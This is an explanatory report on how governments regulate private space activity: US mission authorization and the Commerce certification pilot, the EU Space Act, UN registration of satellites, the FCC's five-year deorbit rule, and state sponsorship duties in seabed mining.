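The United States has no dedicated licence for newer ventures such as satellite repair, private space stations, fuel depots and debris removal. These missions usually still need a radio licence and a payload review, but the FAA and the FCC have only limited authority to decide whether, for example, one company's robot can safely approach and refuel another company's satellite.

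*Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), an article on SpacePolicyOnline.com, describes a decade of failed attempts to fill the gap. In 2015 Congress required the Obama administration to submit a plan, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, as the regulator. Congressional Republicans preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill to give it the role almost passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent Congress a proposal in 2023, just before a House committee was due to consider a different bill, and the effort stalled again.

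In August 2025 President Trump tried to make progress without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14335, which directed the Department of Commerce to propose a process for missions that existing rules do not "clearly or straightforwardly" govern. The department's Office of Space Commerce published a draft that December and a revised version in March 2026, under the name Space Commerce Certification. In July the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the process would start from a "presumption of approval".

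A company applies for a certificate for a particular mission. The Office sends the application to the Departments of War and State, the FAA, the FCC and NASA. If an agency raises concerns, the Office tries to resolve them with the company. If all the agencies agree, the Office issues the certificate. The law firm Cooley's *OSC Releases ‘Call for Interest’ in Space Commerce Certification Pilot Program* (2026) calls the requirements, which include debris mitigation and payload review, "light-touch".

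In August 2026 the Office of Space Commerce invited companies to join a voluntary pilot. Its *Call For Interest* (2026) states that the pilot's certificate has "no direct legal effect" on its own. Participants must still get every licence they need from the FAA and the FCC, which can take the certificate into account or ignore it. The Office hopes that the FCC will eventually accept information from the process in place of some of its own debris requirements, and that the FAA will use it in place of parts of its payload review.

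Nearly 40 companies applied for the Office of Space Commerce's certification pilot, and on 12 November the Office chose four. The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026) names them as Cowboy Space Corporation, Portal Space Systems, Starcloud, and SpaceMD, a subsidiary of the space manufacturer Redwire. The Office is now evaluating their missions and has published its first application form for public comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page.

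The pilot may help companies find their way through the agencies, but Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* (2026) that it could make this harder. The department's authority is also in doubt. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that specific authorization from Congress would be more appropriate after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Brian Babin, the chairman of the House science committee, has not decided whether legislation is necessary.

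The pilot falls well short of complying with Article VI. Companies can decline to take part, and the call for interest does not provide for inspections, regular reports or penalties after the Office issues a certificate. Under Montgomery's reading of the treaty, this would be acceptable. But if Article VI covers all private activities, as its text suggests, the gap remains in late 2026, and closing it would probably require a statute.

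### The EU Space Act

Several European governments already have space laws, but these differ. On 25 June 2025 the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act, a regulation that would set common requirements for safety, cybersecurity and environmental sustainability. Nacimiento (2026), in *EU Space Act*, describes the proposal as an attempt to create the first comprehensive space rules for the whole EU and reduce the differences between member states.

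Under the version of the proposal that member states were discussing in 2026, governments would keep their own authorization procedures, but a European operator would need a certificate that it meets the common requirements. Operators from outside the EU would have to register to provide services there. A common EU register would list successful applicants of both kinds.

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from May, describes governments' changes to the draft regulation. The state where a launch takes place would now issue its certificate, instead of the state where the company is established. Governments could use private bodies, including those in other member states, for technical assessments. The new draft drops a requirement for operators to declare their environmental footprint.

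All the member states were still reserving their position on the text. They disagreed about military and dual-use satellites, the division of powers between national and EU authorities, and the treatment of foreign operators. They also worried that the act would add a second set of procedures on top of national licensing. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's space commissioner, hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe.

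The European Parliament's industry committee approved its own version of the proposed EU Space Act on 19 November 2026, by 72 votes to one with two abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the Council. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that the committee wants to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the environmental footprint rules. Under the committee's version, a decision that a foreign country's rules are equivalent to the EU's would last at most four years, with one possible extension of a year, and would depend on European companies having access to that country's market.

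One of the committee's amendments fits poorly with Article VI. *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026), a summary of the vote by the law firm WH Partners, reports that an authority that missed its deadline could be deemed to have approved certain applications. This would protect companies from slow officials, but a state could then be responsible for a satellite whose safety review was unfinished. The missed deadline would be a poor defence if the state had to show that it had taken care.

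Member states have also asked how the act would affect their liability under the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention. This matters because the member states are parties to the Outer Space Treaty and the EU is not. Under the May text, only the state that certifies an operator could impose stricter requirements than the act's, and only when objectively necessary. If one member state certified a satellite and another launched it, the launching state could be permanently liable for the satellite but have little say over the common safety standards the satellite had to meet.

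## Registering space objects with the United Nations

A government that licenses a satellite knows who operates it, but other governments may not. If the satellite breaks up or passes too close to another, they need to know which state to approach. In resolution 1721 B (1961), the UN General Assembly asked states to report their launches to the Secretary-General. The United States made the first report the next year, covering 72 objects. The resolution gives no reason for the request, but Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell infer in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects and transparency of space* (2018) that Cold War tension made governments want to know what others had in orbit.

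The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, or Registration Convention, made the request an obligation for the states that joined. It opened for signature in January 1975 and entered into force in September 1976. The convention had 78 parties as of January 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Registration Convention*.

### From launch to the Register

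Each launching State must set up a national register and tell the Secretary-General that it exists. The State decides what the register contains. Some governments were slow to announce theirs. Britain began citing its register in UN filings in 1985, according to Jakhu and colleagues, but did not send the formal notice until 2015.

When an object has several launching States, they must jointly choose one of them to register it. The Convention does not specify how or by when they must choose, or what happens if they cannot agree. Payload's *International Partnerships Complicate Space Registry, State Says* quotes Ryan Guglietta of the US State Department, who warned that a single mission may have "10 multinational touches", from building the spacecraft to providing the launch site.

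In practice, governments often decide which state should register a satellite by looking at who controls it. *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), drew on interviews with and questionnaires from 46 states and the European Space Agency. Many of these states consider themselves the state of registry when they, or a company under their jurisdiction, "have their hands on the joystick". One changed its law so that the test is instead who has legal authority over the company controlling the satellite. Others give more weight to ownership, or to which government licensed the mission. The definition of a launching State also varies between languages. Officials from Spanish-speaking countries pointed out that the Spanish text has *promueva*, "promotes", where the English has "procures".

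The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), adopted as resolution 62/101 in December 2007, partly address which state should register an object that has several launching states. If those states have no prior agreement, the one that hosted the launch should contact the others. Each satellite in a shared launch should be entered separately on the register of the state responsible for its operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. This helps only when states agree on which state is responsible, and the resolution is not presented as an authoritative interpretation of the Registration Convention.

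Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and anyone aboard. No state has territory in orbit, so registration makes one state's law apply to the object, much as a flag state's law applies aboard its ships. Registration does not affect liability for damage, so a launching State cannot avoid claims by leaving a satellite off its register.

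### What a filing contains

The state of registry must then send the Secretary-General, "as soon as practicable", the name of the launching State or States, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the object's "general function" and its basic orbital details. These details are the time the object takes to circle the Earth, the tilt of its orbit to the equator, and the orbit's highest and lowest points. The Convention does not require the State to report who owns or operates the object, or whether it can manoeuvre.

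The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) reproduces an American filing for May and June 2025 that shows how little a registration can contain. According to its entry, the SpaceX satellite Starlink-33932 was launched on 2 May and orbits the Earth every 94.26 minutes at a height of about 480 kilometres. The entry gives its function only as the letter C. Other satellites from the same launch are listed up to 75 kilometres lower, presumably because they were still climbing, so a registered orbit can soon be out of date.

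Governments are especially vague about military satellites. Jakhu and colleagues found that no party to the Convention had ever described an object as having military functions, although many such satellites exist. UNOOSA's 2023 study quotes one clearer description, "military communication", and vaguer ones such as "Earth observation". Some governments told UNOOSA that they regard military satellites as "deniable" and exempt from registration, but the Convention contains no such exemption.

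Nobody verifies the information about the satellite in a filing. UNOOSA checks that the filing came through a diplomatic mission or an international organization's headquarters, cites the right legal instrument, does not conflict with the rule of one state of registry, and has no technical faults in its data. It has no power to inspect anything. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps his own catalogue of satellites, lists some of the resulting errors in *Complications*. The United States registered a payload that did not exist, and China registered a satellite that never reached space because its launch failed. Some American entries gave obviously false orbits.

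Resolution 62/101 recommends that states use standard units and report more information, such as when a satellite stops working, moves to a disposal orbit or re-enters the atmosphere. UNOOSA wrote a model form for these recommendations, and more than two-thirds of the registering states in its study use it. Nearly two-thirds named the owner or operator in their latest filing, though the Convention does not require this. The Convention does require states to report when an object has left orbit, but fewer than a third of the parties in the study said they send such notices or will do so. Some had no re-entries to report.

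### How complete the Register is

UNOOSA has published different figures for the share of space objects that states have registered. A UNOOSA web page gave about 88% in July 2025, and the slides for UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) gave about 91.5% in September 2025. In early 2026, UNOOSA's web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* gave about 85%. UNOOSA does not explain the difference. An independent count by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, found 93.8%, but it covered only launches up to the end of 2016.

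| Count | What it covers | Share with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell and colleagues | Payloads launched by the end of 2016; filings up to 1 December 2017 | 7,106 of 7,575 (93.8%) |
| UNOOSA, November 2023 | All satellites since the start of the space age | 15,550 of almost 17,000 (over 91%) |
| UNOOSA web page, July 2025 | Satellites, probes, landers, crewed spacecraft and space station elements ever launched | About 88% |
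| UNOOSA slides, September 2025 | "Functional" objects ever launched | 19,928 of 21,750 (about 91.5%) |
| UNOOSA web page, February 2026 | Same categories as in July 2025 | About 85% |

"Functional" here excludes debris and empty rocket stages but includes satellites that have since stopped working. Excluding rocket stages matters because the United States and France register discarded ones, while Russia registers only payloads. Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026) builds its chart from these filings, so it misses launches that nobody reported. It credits a satellite to the country that commissioned its launch, and counts a joint launch once for each country involved but only once in the world total.

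Delay probably accounts for much of the gap. Governments in UNOOSA's study took from days to years to file. The United States sent its filing for May and June 2025 on 29 September, and UNOOSA entered the data on 3 October, by which time Starlink-33932 had been in orbit for five months. The public document is dated 23 December, and UNOOSA still listed it as in process two months later. But one government enters satellites in its national register when it authorizes them, before launch, and can file about two weeks after the operator reports the actual orbit.

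UNOOSA registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to its own post, which Gondola reproduces. The Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026) counts 4,434 satellites that reached orbit that year. The first figure is 59% of the second, but this is not a compliance rate, because some of the satellites registered in 2025 had launched earlier and many launched late in the year would be registered only in 2026. Delay alone can leave many satellites unregistered. If every government took four months to register a satellite, about the middle of the range in the American filing, roughly 1,500 satellites would be awaiting registration at any time at the 2025 launch rate. By comparison, UNOOSA's September 2025 figures imply that about 1,800 objects had no entry.

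Large constellations add to this backlog. BryceTech's *Smallsats by the Numbers 2026* (2026) reports that Starlink and similar broadband networks made up 79% of the 4,466 small satellites launched in 2025. A government may license a whole constellation at once, but the Convention requires an entry for each satellite, and the American filing for two months runs to 34 pages. These satellites are otherwise easy to register, since hundreds of them share an operator and a design. Because of these constellations, the completeness of the Register now depends heavily on how quickly a few governments submit their entries. The European Space Agency counts about 28,570 satellites placed in orbit by November 2026. If UNOOSA's 85% applied to that total, more than 4,000 would be missing from the Register.

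Some satellites are never registered. Of the 469 unregistered payloads in McDowell and colleagues' count, 409 were launched before 2016, at least 23 months before the count ended. McDowell found that the United States, China, Israel and Saudi Arabia had the most unregistered satellites among those launched before 2014, and attributed most cases to oversight or confusion about which state should file. States outside the Convention can report voluntarily under the 1961 resolution, as Kenya, Malaysia and Thailand have done.

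Registration has been a particular problem for commercial satellites. *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations* (Lala, 2008) found that about 15% of the geostationary satellites launched by the end of 2007 were unregistered, mainly those of commercial operators and of states outside the Convention. Britain denied in 2002 that it was a launching State for the satellites of Inmarsat, a London-based international organization that later became a private company. The Netherlands similarly refused to act as state of registry for New Skies, a company based there. McDowell treats the satellites these two governments declined to register as the responsibility of the states that launched them, chiefly France, arguing that those states should have made sure someone else took responsibility.

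### When a satellite changes hands in orbit

Suppose a company buys a launch abroad and its own government registers the satellite. The company later sells the satellite to a firm in a country that had no part in the launch. The buyer's state is now probably responsible under Article VI for how the firm uses the satellite, and it can license the firm and inspect its control room. But the Convention defines the state of registry as a launching State, so on a strict reading the buyer's state can never register the satellite.

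If a satellite is sold to a foreign company and the seller's state keeps the registration, that state also keeps jurisdiction and control under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. But the people operating the satellite now work for the buyer in another country, so the buyer's government would have to enforce any order to lower its orbit. If the satellite hits another one, any claim still goes to the original launching States, and the buyer's state may owe nothing.

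Some governments solve this by moving the registration. Sweden bought the British satellite Marcopolo 1 and took over its registration in 1999. Jakhu and colleagues argue that a state may volunteer to become a launching State, as long as no other state successfully objects, and can then register a satellite that one of its companies has bought. This stretches the definition of a launching State, since the buyer's state neither launched the satellite nor procured the launch. But it would place jurisdiction and supervision with the same state and give victims an additional state to claim from, because the original launching States cannot renounce their status. Registration practice is already looser than the treaty text, and the United States noted in its 2025 filing that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for everything it registers.

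The worst outcome of a sale is that the seller's state removes the satellite from its register and the buyer's state declines to add it. Some national laws provide for removal after a sale. One government in UNOOSA's study requires the selling operator to supply a letter in which the foreign buyer promises that the buyer's state will register the satellite. This is weak protection because a company cannot commit its government. Another government learned of a transfer only after the companies had arranged it. Some states keep a supplementary register of satellites that their companies operate but the states themselves did not launch. Other governments can use it to find out whom to contact, but it is unclear whether such a listing gives the state jurisdiction under Article VIII.

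Resolution 62/101 leaves open who should register a satellite after a sale. Under its recommendations, the state of registry, together with the appropriate state, "could" tell the UN the date of the change, the new owner or operator, and any change of orbital position or function. If there is no state of registry, the appropriate state could send the information itself.

### What the Register does for supervision

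A regulator could not supervise a satellite from its entry in the Register. The entry gives the orbit at a single point in time, does not have to name the operator, and does not show the licence conditions. Governments and operators need tracking data from radars and telescopes to know a satellite's current position. Even the international designators that most filings use come from a catalogue that the US Space Force maintains.

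The Register is more useful before launch, because a state has to agree to be the state of registry. Some launch companies will not fly a foreign satellite until its owner has found a government to register it. States with launch sites have occasionally registered foreign satellites themselves, reluctantly, to avoid leaving them unregistered in orbit. A government that must register a satellite also has a reason to find out who will operate it, so registration helps support licensing.

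After launch, a register entry identifies the government that other states can complain to. It is a less reliable guide to who would pay for damage, given the American disclaimer. In early 2026, the searchable index that also lists unregistered objects was offline because of changes to UNOOSA's website.

The Convention has no inspectors or penalties, yet states have registered most of what they launched. One likely reason is that others can see the omissions. Tracking networks detect satellites whether or not governments report them, so McDowell could publish a list of unregistered satellites in the 1990s. Canada and France registered all of their missing satellites after the list's first edition, and Spain and South Korea followed in 1996.

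## How voluntary debris guidelines became licence conditions

None of the UN space treaties limits how long a dead satellite may stay in orbit. Today's limits began as advice from space agencies, and national regulators made them binding by writing them into licences. The clearest example is the deadline for removing satellites from low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 kilometres above the ground. In 2002 space agencies recommended a limit of 25 years, and in 2022 the FCC adopted a limit of five years for commercial operators that need its approval.

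A satellite in low orbit eventually falls because traces of atmosphere slow it down. This takes years from a few hundred kilometres up, but it can take centuries from 1,000 kilometres. The operator of a higher satellite therefore has to save fuel to lower its orbit and keep control of it until that is done. Geostationary satellites, almost 36,000 kilometres up, are too far away to bring down, so their operators are supposed to raise them into a disposal orbit above the busy geostationary ring.

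### From advice to condition

The American, European, Japanese and Russian space agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) in 1993. The guidelines it published in 2002 became the baseline for later policies, national laws and technical standards, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). The guidelines aim to reduce the debris released in normal operation, prevent explosions, avoid collisions, and remove satellites and rocket stages at the end of their missions. In low orbit, removal should take no more than 25 years.

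In 2007, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted its own guidelines, based on the IADC's, and the General Assembly endorsed the UN version. It is vaguer than the IADC's because it discourages a long-term presence in low orbit without giving a number of years. It also states that it is not legally binding.

Neither document binds states or companies. But a government that licenses satellites has to decide whether an applicant's plans are safe enough, and the guidelines gave officials a ready-made test. Until 2026, for example, Canada's industry department (ISED), which issues satellite radio licences, required applicants to submit a debris plan consistent with the IADC guidelines, including the 25-year limit (ISED, *Decision on Changes to Licensing Requirements and Conditions of Licence*, 2026). A company that rejected that limit could not get a licence, even though no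 treaty required Canada to impose it.

France wrote the 25-year limit into its 2011 technical regulations, which CNES uses to check missions. This gives operators a fixed legal text, while a licence condition that refers to outside guidelines depends on what a committee of space agencies decides. But the government has to amend the fixed text when the guidelines improve.

ISO 24113, the main international standard on debris, turns the guidelines' general aims into requirements that a manufacturer can design for and an assessor can check. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Customers can require it in a purchase contract, so a manufacturer may have to meet it even if its own government has no debris rules.

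In the United States, debris limits came in through radio licensing. In 2004, the FCC concluded that its governing statute, the Communications Act, gave it authority over debris. The Space Review points out that debris is not directly related to the agency's core authority over radio. Rosenworcel (2022), then FCC chair, relied on the 2004 decision in a letter to members of Congress about the agency's legal powers. She cited the provisions under which the FCC grants licences in the public interest and encourages the effective use of radio.

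That reasoning is plausible, since a satellite destroyed by debris cannot transmit. It could also justify regulating almost anything that might damage a satellite. CircleID's *Who Should Regulate Space?* reports that Congress has challenged the FCC's authority over satellite safety. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not count on judges to defer to it.

### The five-year rule

The FCC adopted the new limit on 29 September 2022 by four votes to none. Defense Daily's *FCC Adopts 5-Year Rule for Deorbiting Satellites* reports that operators must dispose of satellites in low orbit as soon as practicable, and no later than five years after completing the mission. The previous limit was a recommendation without legal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As LEO Industry Grows, FCC Adopts Rule to Limit Space Debris*.

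The FCC reasoned that leaving satellites to come down over decades was no longer sustainable. Commissioners cited forecasts of tens of thousands of new satellites within ten years, SpaceNews reported, and one of them, Geoffrey Starks, argued that most new systems did not need 25 years. The industry got two years to adapt. The Federal Register (2024) did not announce until August 2024, near the end of that period, that the White House budget office had approved the information the FCC would collect from applicants.

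*Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* notes that the rule covers foreign operators with access to the American market as well as American licensees. The FCC cannot order a Spanish company to remove a satellite that serves only Spain. But if the company wants American customers, it has to accept the five-year limit, and it has to build its whole constellation to that standard because the same satellites usually serve every country they pass over. Many operators are in this position. The Spanish company Sateliot and the Canadian company Telesat both filed comments on the American rules and on Canada's.

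Canada adopted the five-year limit in April 2026, partly to match the FCC. The Department of National Defence, the University of Victoria and some companies objected that the change would be costly for research missions and startups. ISED replied that five years was feasible even for small satellites, citing NASA's estimate that most small satellites below 400 kilometres come down within that time. ISED also followed the FCC's view of which satellites are large enough to track. It now requires satellites in low orbit to measure at least 10 centimetres in their smallest dimension, a requirement Swarm's first satellites would not have met.

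Canada also limited how strict its rules would be because it wanted to match other countries. ISED had proposed requiring each satellite in a constellation to have a 99% chance of successful disposal. Companies objected that this would disadvantage them against American competitors, because the FCC treats 99% only as a goal for large constellations. France requires at least 95% for constellations of more than 50 satellites. ISED settled on 90% for every satellite and encouraged operators to aim for 99%. In a constellation of 10,000 satellites, a 90% success rate would leave 1,000 dead satellites in orbit, compared with 100 at a 99% rate.

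### Enforcing a promise

The FCC (2023) announced its first enforcement action over space debris on 2 October 2023. It concerned EchoStar-7, a geostationary television satellite that DISH had operated since 2002. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the satellite was exempt from the FCC's general rule on disposal heights, but that in 2012 DISH and the FCC had established a plan for its retirement. The plan required DISH to keep enough fuel to raise the satellite at least 300 kilometres above the geostationary ring. In 2022 DISH told the FCC that fuel was low, and the satellite reached only 122 kilometres above the ring.

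DISH admitted liability, paid $150,000 and agreed to follow a compliance plan. The case did not involve the five-year rule, but it shows how a licence can make a company's own promise binding. DISH had to reach 300 kilometres because its own plan gave that figure and its licence required it to follow the plan. Neither a treaty nor the FCC's general rule required that distance.

DISH's penalty was a sixth of what Swarm paid, though DISH was a far larger company. An operator can keep a satellite earning money by using the fuel saved for disposal, so a small penalty may not be enough to make the operator retire the satellite in time. The FCC also learned of the problem when too little fuel was left to fix it.

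The five-year rule has the same weakness. A regulator grants the licence before launch, the satellite may work for years, and the operator then has up to five more years to remove it. The transition period ended in September 2024, so a satellite launched since then cannot exceed the five-year limit before autumn 2029. By the time a satellite breaches the limit, its operator may have gone bankrupt. The regulator would then have nobody to fine, though the launching States would still be liable for damage.

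Regulators could reduce this problem by taking a deposit. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on performance bonds, under which an operator would put up money and get it back if it disposed of its satellite successfully. Its 2022 order shortened the disposal deadline without requiring a bond. A bond would tie up capital for many years, which would be hardest on startups, but it would give the regulator some leverage over a company about to fail.

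The start of the five years can also be unclear. ISED first proposed counting from the end of a satellite's primary function. The Canadian Space Agency objected that many satellites do useful work long after their planned missions, and that extending a mission can avoid launching a replacement. Under the final definition, a satellite's life ends when it has completed its missions, run out of fuel or failed beyond recovery. This definition is sensible, but it lets an operator delay the deadline by finding its satellite another mission.

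### The 2026 rewrite

On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted Part 100, a new set of satellite rules to replace Part 25. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Set to Consider Rewrite of Satellite Licensing Rules* (2026) reported beforehand that the existing debris rules would remain in place. The five-year de-orbit limit remained, but its wording changed. The FCC had proposed that applicants certify that their satellites will de-orbit within five years, but in the final version they certify that the satellites "will be designed and operated to de-orbit" within that time.

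Amazon and Telesat had argued that nobody can guarantee future events outside their control, and the FCC agreed. In the terms used for states' duties, the FCC moved the rule from an obligation of result towards an obligation of conduct. If debris hits a well-designed satellite and it stays in orbit for 30 years, its operator has probably complied. As in seabed law, the drawback is that the FCC may have to show that the design or operation was inadequate in order to punish an operator.

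The FCC also no longer has to review or approve a debris plan before granting a licence, though applicants must still submit one and keep it up to date. It relies instead on the applicant's certification under penalty of perjury, on comments from the public and competitors, and on enforcement afterwards. Verizon warned that this could leave more errors unchecked. The FCC thought the benefits of faster licensing outweighed the risk, because operators could lose their authorizations for certifying falsely.

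An applicant that cannot certify that it meets a requirement can still ask for a waiver or explain why its system is in the public interest. It loses the presumption in its favour, so the FCC examines that part of the application more closely. Some flexibility is reasonable for unusual missions, but how strict the five-year limit is in practice depends on how willing the FCC is to refuse these requests.

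Other parts of the rewrite strengthen supervision after launch. Operators must share data on their satellites' positions and file periodic safety reports, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*, and existing licensees will generally have to comply too. On balance, the FCC has shifted effort from checking plans before launch to monitoring operators afterwards. This could work well for collision avoidance, where problems show up quickly in tracking data. It is less suited to disposal, where a problem may become known too late to fix, as with EchoStar-7.

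### Compliance and the growth of debris

ESA estimates every year how many operators follow the disposal guidelines. Its estimates are uncertain because they rely on tracking data and predictions of how long each abandoned object will stay in orbit. The wide ranges below mostly reflect changes over the period.

| Objects | Met the 25-year limit | Met the five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites under 1,000 kg in low orbit, missions ended since 2020 | 86–99%, without needing to manoeuvre | – |
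| Satellites over 1,000 kg in low orbit, missions ended since 2020 | 57% | – |
| Satellites in low orbit that had to manoeuvre to comply, last decade | 5–85%, rising | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit that had to manoeuvre to comply | 45–90%, rising but levelling off | 30–80% |
| Share of all satellite mass reaching end of life in low orbit, last decade | 40–90% | – |
| Share of all rocket-stage mass reaching end of life in low orbit, last decade | 60–90% | – |

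In the geostationary region, where the test is whether the operator moved the satellite out of the way, 70–90% succeeded over the last decade.

Small satellites have high rates of compliance with debris guidelines largely because they fly in low orbits. Constellations such as Starlink use these orbits, and almost 90% of constellation satellites would come down within 25 years even if their operators did nothing. Companies have commercial reasons to fly low, including shorter signal delays, so the high compliance rates are weak evidence that licence conditions changed anyone's behaviour. Satellites that have to manoeuvre to comply are a better test. Their success rate has risen, but ESA links part of that improvement to constellations too.

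ESA concludes that compliance with either limit is still too low for a sustainable environment. Even the common target of 90% successful disposal would not reduce the amount of debris, and ESA thinks the rate will soon have to approach 100%. If all launches stopped today, collisions among objects already in low orbit would still produce more debris. If current trends continue, ESA's index of long-term collision risk will reach four times the level ESA regards as a first target for sustainability.

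A disposal deadline also addresses only part of the problem. Explosions and other break-ups have so far produced more debris than collisions have. About ten accidental break-ups a year have occurred over the past two decades, and break-ups in 2024 added more than 3,000 trackable fragments, mostly because of faults in propulsion systems. Faster disposal also has a drawback, because more objects fall to Earth. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered the atmosphere in 2025. The risk to any one person is extremely low, but ESA expects the total number of casualties to grow unless designs become safer.

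The American five-year rule does not cover the rocket stages that put satellites in orbit, because launches are the FAA's responsibility. According to *Space Debris Regulations*, a summary on the commercial website SpaceNexus, the FAA has withdrawn its proposed disposal rule for upper stages and will keep setting conditions case by case. The share of rocket stages that operators deliberately steer back into the atmosphere nevertheless rose from 10% to more than 65% in a decade.

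Adoption is also uneven between countries. ESA cut its own limit to five years in 2023 and added a cap on the risk of collision before re-entry, but these rules bind only ESA's projects. A company that sells no services in the United States or Canada can still launch under a government that accepts 25 years or sets no limit. Governments' own satellites are even harder to regulate this way, because a military does not need a foreign regulator's permission to serve its own forces.

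## What a state owes when it sponsors a seabed miner

The space treaties leave governments to work out how closely to watch their companies. Seabed law gives them more guidance, because ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber has set out the responsibilities a state takes on when it sponsors a company to explore or mine the Area. The Chamber's advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), followed Nauru's questions about its own potential liability.

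### Why a company needs a sponsor

Sponsorship extends the rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which by themselves bind only states, to mining companies. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) applies its rules to the company through a contract, and the sponsoring state uses its own legal system to make the company comply. A state that mines the seabed itself needs no sponsor because UNCLOS already binds it, although at least two such states sent the ISA sponsorship documents.

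A seabed mining company must obtain and keep the sponsorship of both its state of nationality and the state of effective control, if the two differ. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) was a Nauruan company, but Poisel's *Deep Seabed Mining* reports that when it applied to the ISA in 2008, it was a subsidiary of Nautilus Minerals, which was listed on stock exchanges in Toronto and London. By 2012, two Nauruan foundations owned NORI, and a former chief executive of Nautilus sat on its board. The chamber did not rule on who controlled NORI or any other applicant.

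States are free to refuse sponsorship, so any state whose sponsorship a company needs can stop its application. The chamber described sponsorship as "a specific act emanating from the will of the State". In practice the act is a certificate, filed with the company's application, in which the government declares that it "assumes responsibility" under the relevant articles. A government can therefore examine the company and set terms before it accepts any duties.

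The chamber also held that a sponsor serves the common interest of all states, because the minerals are the common heritage of mankind and UNCLOS obliges the sponsor to assist the ISA. This role is hard for a government that also wants its company to succeed. Nauru told the ISA that it could not take part in seabed mining without private partners, so it had its own reasons to keep NORI in business.

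French (2011), in *From the Depths*, sees sponsorship as evidence that states can invent new ways to bring private companies under international rules when they need to. But he warns against drawing broad lessons from it because the seabed regime is so unusual.

### Which operations the duties cover

A sponsor's duties apply to "activities in the Area", so the chamber had to define that term. The term covers drilling, dredging, lifting minerals to the surface, removing water from them, and dumping unwanted material at sea, but not carrying the minerals to port or extracting the metal at a plant on land. The ISA's regulations defined exploration and exploitation more broadly, but the judges followed UNCLOS because the regulations are subordinate to it.

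The judges included water removal and dumping partly because these are among the most environmentally hazardous operations. Leaving them out would have freed sponsors from any duty to control them. The ASIL note on the opinion points out that some potentially harmful parts of the business are still excluded, which matters for liability. For example, if a ship carrying nodules to port sank and polluted a coast, the victims would probably have to rely on other rules, such as those governing the state whose flag the ship flew.

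Prospecting, the preliminary search for deposits, needs no sponsor. But the chamber suggested that parts of its opinion might apply to prospecting, because miners often treat it as the first stage of exploration.

### Due diligence over the contractor

The chamber read the "responsibility to ensure" in Article 139 of UNCLOS as an obligation to make adequate efforts. It called this a primary obligation, and used "liability" for the secondary obligations that follow a breach, such as paying compensation.

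The judges checked their reading against the other official languages. The French text, for example, requires states to *veiller à* compliance, which suggests watching over the contractor rather than guaranteeing what it does. The state has to watch over compliance with UNCLOS, the ISA's rules and the contractor's contract, even though the state is not a party to that contract.

Because this is a duty of due diligence, any dispute will be about whether the state made enough effort. The chamber tied the required care roughly to risk, so exploration generally requires more care than prospecting, and commercial mining more than exploration. Different minerals may also need different standards. Nodules lie on the seabed, while polymetallic sulphides form around hot springs in volcanic areas, so experience with one may be a poor guide to the dangers of the other.

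The standard also changes over time. The ISA's nodule regulations of 2000 included a standard contract clause referring to the best technology available to the contractor. Its sulphide regulations of 2010 went further and required "best environmental practices". The chamber concluded that states should read the older regulations in light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to. A government already sponsoring a nodule company therefore had to expect more of it after 2010, although neither had signed anything new.

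This keeps the duty up to date without a treaty amendment, but makes it harder for a government to know in advance whether it is doing enough. That is especially so for commercial mining, where there was no existing practice in 2011 to use as a comparison.

### Duties the state owes directly

Besides watching over the contractor, a sponsor has duties of its own, which the chamber called "direct obligations". The most important are these:

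| Duty | What the sponsoring state must do |
|---|---|
| Assist the ISA | Take all measures necessary to help the ISA secure compliance |
| Precaution | Act on plausible signs of risk even when the scientific evidence is insufficient |
| Best environmental practices | Apply them, with no allowance for a state's limited capabilities |
| Emergency guarantees | If the contractor has not guaranteed that it can obey an emergency order, make it do so or help the ISA respond |
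| Compensation | Let victims of marine pollution claim against the company under national law |
| Environmental impact assessment | Make the contractor carry one out, and cooperate with the ISA in monitoring the effects of mining |

The precautionary approach comes from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which is not binding. The ISA's regulations made it binding on sponsors, and the chamber added that it forms part of due diligence even where the regulations do not apply. If a few samples from early tests suggested that sediment stirred up by a nodule collector drifts much further than expected and smothers seabed animals, a sponsor that ignored them until better evidence arrived would breach its duty. But Principle 15 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and requires only cost-effective measures. It also applies to states "according to their capabilities", so it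 may require more of a rich sponsor than a poor one.

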